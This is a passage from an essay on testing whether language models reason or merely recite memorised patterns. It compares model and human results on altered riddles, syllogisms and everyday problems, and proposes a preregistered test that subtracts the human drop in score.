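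| Who answered | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |

About 91% of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles came from looking for a trick. People more often made the opposite mistake of taking genuine riddles too literally.

Fascendini and colleagues tested which riddles each model had memorised by giving it the first 40% of a genuine riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version, as the mimicry objection predicts. The result could have been different, since someone can remember a riddle and still read a new one carefully.

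People who read the same words mostly gave the plain answer, even though "How is this possible?" suggests that there is a trick. The question's wording is therefore also not a good excuse for a model's answer that assumes one.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than people on the altered riddles and looked for a trick in only about 3% of them. It had recalled 13 of the 30 originals almost word for word, as many as Claude Opus 4.6, which scored lowest on the altered versions. So a model can memorize a riddle and still adjust when the question changes. Fascendini and colleagues conclude that current language models lack this flexibility, but that is too broad, because one of the nine they tested largely had it.

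The comparison was uneven, since people had as long as they liked and the researchers report that no model used a thinking mode. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a similar study of eleven models, prompts that encouraged structured thinking reliably improved the answers to altered puzzles but did not close the gap. Thinking would therefore probably have helped some of the nine models, though we can't say by how much.

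The other difference is that the researchers discarded eight human answers because the person already knew the riddle, but kept the models' answers to riddles the models had memorized. People who know an original can fall for an altered version too. Many people say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the story is about Noah. It would be fairer to teach people the 30 riddles first and give them the altered versions a few weeks later.

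### Mistakes that people share

Logic problems show the opposite risk, of blaming models for a weakness that people share. Many people accept the argument that because every student reads, and some readers write essays, some students must write essays. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the essay writers might all be non-students. People are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form that ends "Therefore some students are professors", because they don't believe the conclusion.

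*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested people and several models, including GPT-3.5, on newly written problems of this kind. Both people and models were more accurate when the logically correct answer was also the believable one. They tended to accept believable conclusions whether or not these followed from the premises and, to a lesser extent, to reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

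A second task used four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Checking the rule requires turning over the D and the 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it. People often choose the D and the 3 instead. They do better when the rule is familiar, such as having to be 21 to drink alcohol, and so did the models. In earlier research that Lampinen and colleagues cite, even academic mathematicians solved the abstract version less than half the time. If real reasoners had to ignore a problem's content, many of these mathematicians wouldn't qualify either.

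The critic can reply that models learned from human writing and may have copied our mistakes. Lampinen and colleagues consider this possibility, but they also suggest that people and models may have acquired the same habit separately, because most of what either encounters is believable and expecting that usually helps. Since both explanations fit, human-like errors don't show that a model reasons, but the critic can't use them as evidence that it doesn't.

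Some newer models have almost lost this weakness. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that a small Llama model scored 82% when logic and belief agreed and 35% when they conflicted, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% and 98.6%. Anyone who took the effect of belief as a sign of mimicry should count its near disappearance in Gemini 2.5 Pro as evidence against mimicry in that model.

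*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) compared 142 people with 46 models on everyday problems, some of which differed by a single word. In one problem, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The intended answer is "colder", but people and models often chose "warmer", though both did well when the soup was on the stove. Across all the problems, people got 71% right, GPT-5.2 got 87% and DeepSeek-R1 got 90%.

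When people in a second group saw their missed questions again, they tended to repeat their mistakes and wrote down reasons for them, so these errors were not just lapses of attention. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that if such errors showed that models don't really reason, we would have to draw the "dubious conclusion" that people don't either. They think people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning.

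However, some of these apparent errors may be reasonable answers. When the item on the table was coffee, 79% of people said that it would get colder, but when it was stew, fewer than 1% did. People usually turn on a stove to cook something like stew, so a reader may reasonably assume that Ali is heating it. If nearly everyone fails a question, the question itself may be flawed. *Response* (2023), an early criticism of claims about GPT-3, used human scores to confirm that its altered problems were valid, not to set a standard for GPT-3 to meet.

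### Ability that a test can hide

A low score can also reflect the conditions of a test. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without being competent, while a competent student may panic and fail. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily use this distinction to discount a model's successes, but rarely to excuse its failures.

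Developmental psychologists have long faced this problem with children, who may know something but be unable to follow the test's instructions. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found a similar problem in language models. For example, a researcher can ask a model which sentence is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". A less demanding test skips the question and compares the probabilities the model gives the two sentences. Across several kinds of task, models did worse under the more demanding method, and the gap was largest for small models.

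Test conditions can also favour one side. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses. Unlike the models, the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

A defender can abuse the distinction by saying, after any failure, that the ability was there but hidden. That explanation is ad hoc unless the defender names the obstacle and predicts that removing it will raise the score. Lampinen's examples tested an explanation in this way, because the score might have stayed low. Explanations of people's errors need the same kind of test. Many of the people who misjudged the soup repeated the mistake, so it isn't enough to say they were careless.

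A dispute about letter puzzles shows how removing an obstacle from a test can raise a new question. In these puzzles, a solver sees that *abcd* becomes *abce* and has to change another string in the same way. The altered versions show the solver a shuffled alphabet to use instead. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) reports that people did better on average than GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Webb, Holyoak and Lu had already responded to earlier results of this kind in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They suspected that the models had trouble with counting places in the alphabet rather than with seeing the analogy, and found that GPT-4 reached roughly human level when it could count by running code.

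This supports their explanation, but GPT-4 with a code interpreter is a different system from GPT-4 alone. A critic could still say that the model can't solve the puzzles by itself, and a defender could answer that people had help too, because they could keep looking back at the printed alphabet. Both can be true, so a fair test has to report scores with and without tools.

### Subtracting the human drop

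Suppose a model scores 95% on ordinary problems and 80% on altered ones, while people score 90% and 78%. The model's drop is 15 points and the human drop is 12, so the excess is

(95 − 80) − (90 − 78) = 15 − 12 = 3 points

If the alteration made the problems harder for everyone, only those 3 points suggest a weakness specific to the model. Reporting the 15 points alone would blame the model mostly for something people do too.

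The 3 points could easily be luck. With 200 independent answers in each of the four groups, the margin of error on the excess is more than 9 points. Getting it down to 3 would take about 2,000 answers per group.

The 100% ceiling on scores can also distort the figure, because an easy test doesn't measure how well a solver would do on harder problems. If the model could have handled much harder problems under the usual rule, its 95% understates its ability, and the 15-point drop understates what it lost. The model's decline looks larger relative to people's when measured in errors instead of points, since its errors quadrupled from 5% to 20% while people's rose 2.2 times, from 10% to 22%. If people were the ones near the ceiling, the distortion would make the model look worse than it is. The simplest remedy is to choose problems on which both score well below 100% under the usual rule.

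Subtraction is also valid only if the alteration affects both groups in a comparable way. In *The Riddle Riddle*, models' scores fell by 34 points and people's rose by 30, which would give an excess of 64. But for people who had never heard the riddles, removing the trick made the questions easier. The 64 points therefore combine the models' dependence on memory with people's difficulty in solving riddles.

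### A test that could come out either way

Suppose a critic predicts that a model will fall back on familiar answers when a rule changes, and a defender predicts that it will adapt about as well as people do. They could test this with a calendar whose week has no Wednesday. If today is Monday, ten days from now is a Saturday in the six-day week, but a solver who follows the usual procedure will say Thursday.

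The organisers should pick the changed rules and write the problems after the model's training has ended. This matters most for commercial models, because outsiders can't search their training data. The organisers should keep only problems where the old rule gives a wrong answer, and record how often each solver gives that answer. If the old rule gives "Thursday", that answer suggests recitation, whereas a different wrong answer, such as "Friday", is more likely to be a slip in counting.

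Researchers then need to match the ordinary and altered problems for difficulty. They could try both kinds on a group of people and keep those solved about equally often, perhaps 75% of the time. A second group should take the final test, because some problems will have seemed easy or hard to the first group by chance. Both groups should practise the usual rule beforehand, or only the model will have a strong habit to overcome. People and models should also get the same instructions and examples.

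The result has to include the number of attempts. If a model solves a problem 40% of the time, its chance of getting at least one right answer in ten attempts is 1 − 0.6^10, or 99.4%. A report that counts the best of ten would make this model look nearly perfect. The main score should therefore come from one answer per problem, for people as well as models. The organisers should also say whether the model could think before answering, search the web or run code, and whether people had paper.

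Finally, the critic and the defender have to agree on a threshold before anyone sees an answer. They might settle on these:

| Excess drop in the model | What they would conclude | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points or more | The model depends on the usual rule more than people do | Whether it also has a general procedure, and whether a later model would do better |
| Under 5 points | The critic's prediction failed for this model and these problems | How the model adapts, whether it would do so elsewhere, and whether it knows what the words mean |
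| 5 to 10 points | Neither prediction succeeded | Whether a larger test would decide between them |

Agreeing on the numbers in advance matters more than their exact values, though the test must be large enough to distinguish 5 points from 10. A low score on both versions would not support the critic, because the model might just be bad at calendars.

### How close existing tests come

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) meets several of these conditions. Zhang fixed the pass criteria beforehand and asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to work out and apply the laws of three unfamiliar worlds. In one, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration, so a moving object stops as soon as nothing pushes it. Six of fifteen runs passed in that world, and six of fifteen passed in a world based on Aristotle's physics.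 None passed in the third world, which changes the laws in four areas of physics. There the models almost always correctly predicted whether a quantity would rise or fall, but often calculated the amount from real-world laws.

That looks like recitation interfering with reasoning. But Zhang reports no human results, so we don't know whether physics students would also fall back on the laws they had learned. If they did so just as often, the language models' failures would be little evidence of mimicry. Zhang could find out by giving students the same observations and marking their work by the same criteria.

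Other researchers have tried to get commitments from the people in the dispute. Trott's *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?* urged both sides to state what would count as evidence for or against understanding. *Numberwang*, a small preregistered experiment in which models had to discover hidden rules about lists of numbers, asked readers to predict the result of a larger follow-up and to say whether a surprising result would change their minds. It asked those who said no how to improve the experiment. This is close to the concession test, except that the readers had no part in designing the experiment and there was no agreed threshold.

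Consciousness research offers a more complete model, the adversarial collaboration, in which scientists who disagree design a test together. Yang, Baillet and colleagues compared two theories of consciousness in an experiment with 256 people. Before the experiment, supporters of both theories and a neutral group registered the design, the conflicting predictions and how they would interpret the results. Registering interpretations in advance would be especially useful for language models, because their critics and defenders often accept the same score and disagree about what it means. The two sides did not jointly design any of the studies of mimicry described so far.

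The two sides could also commit to a test before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) recommends registering a study for a model that no company has released yet, with criteria clear enough that an outsider could tell which new release qualifies. Critics could not then object that a system that passed was the wrong kind of model, and defenders could not wait for one that did better. But if the organisers published the problems along with the plan, the new model might train on them. They should publish only the method for writing the problems, and write the problems after the model's release.
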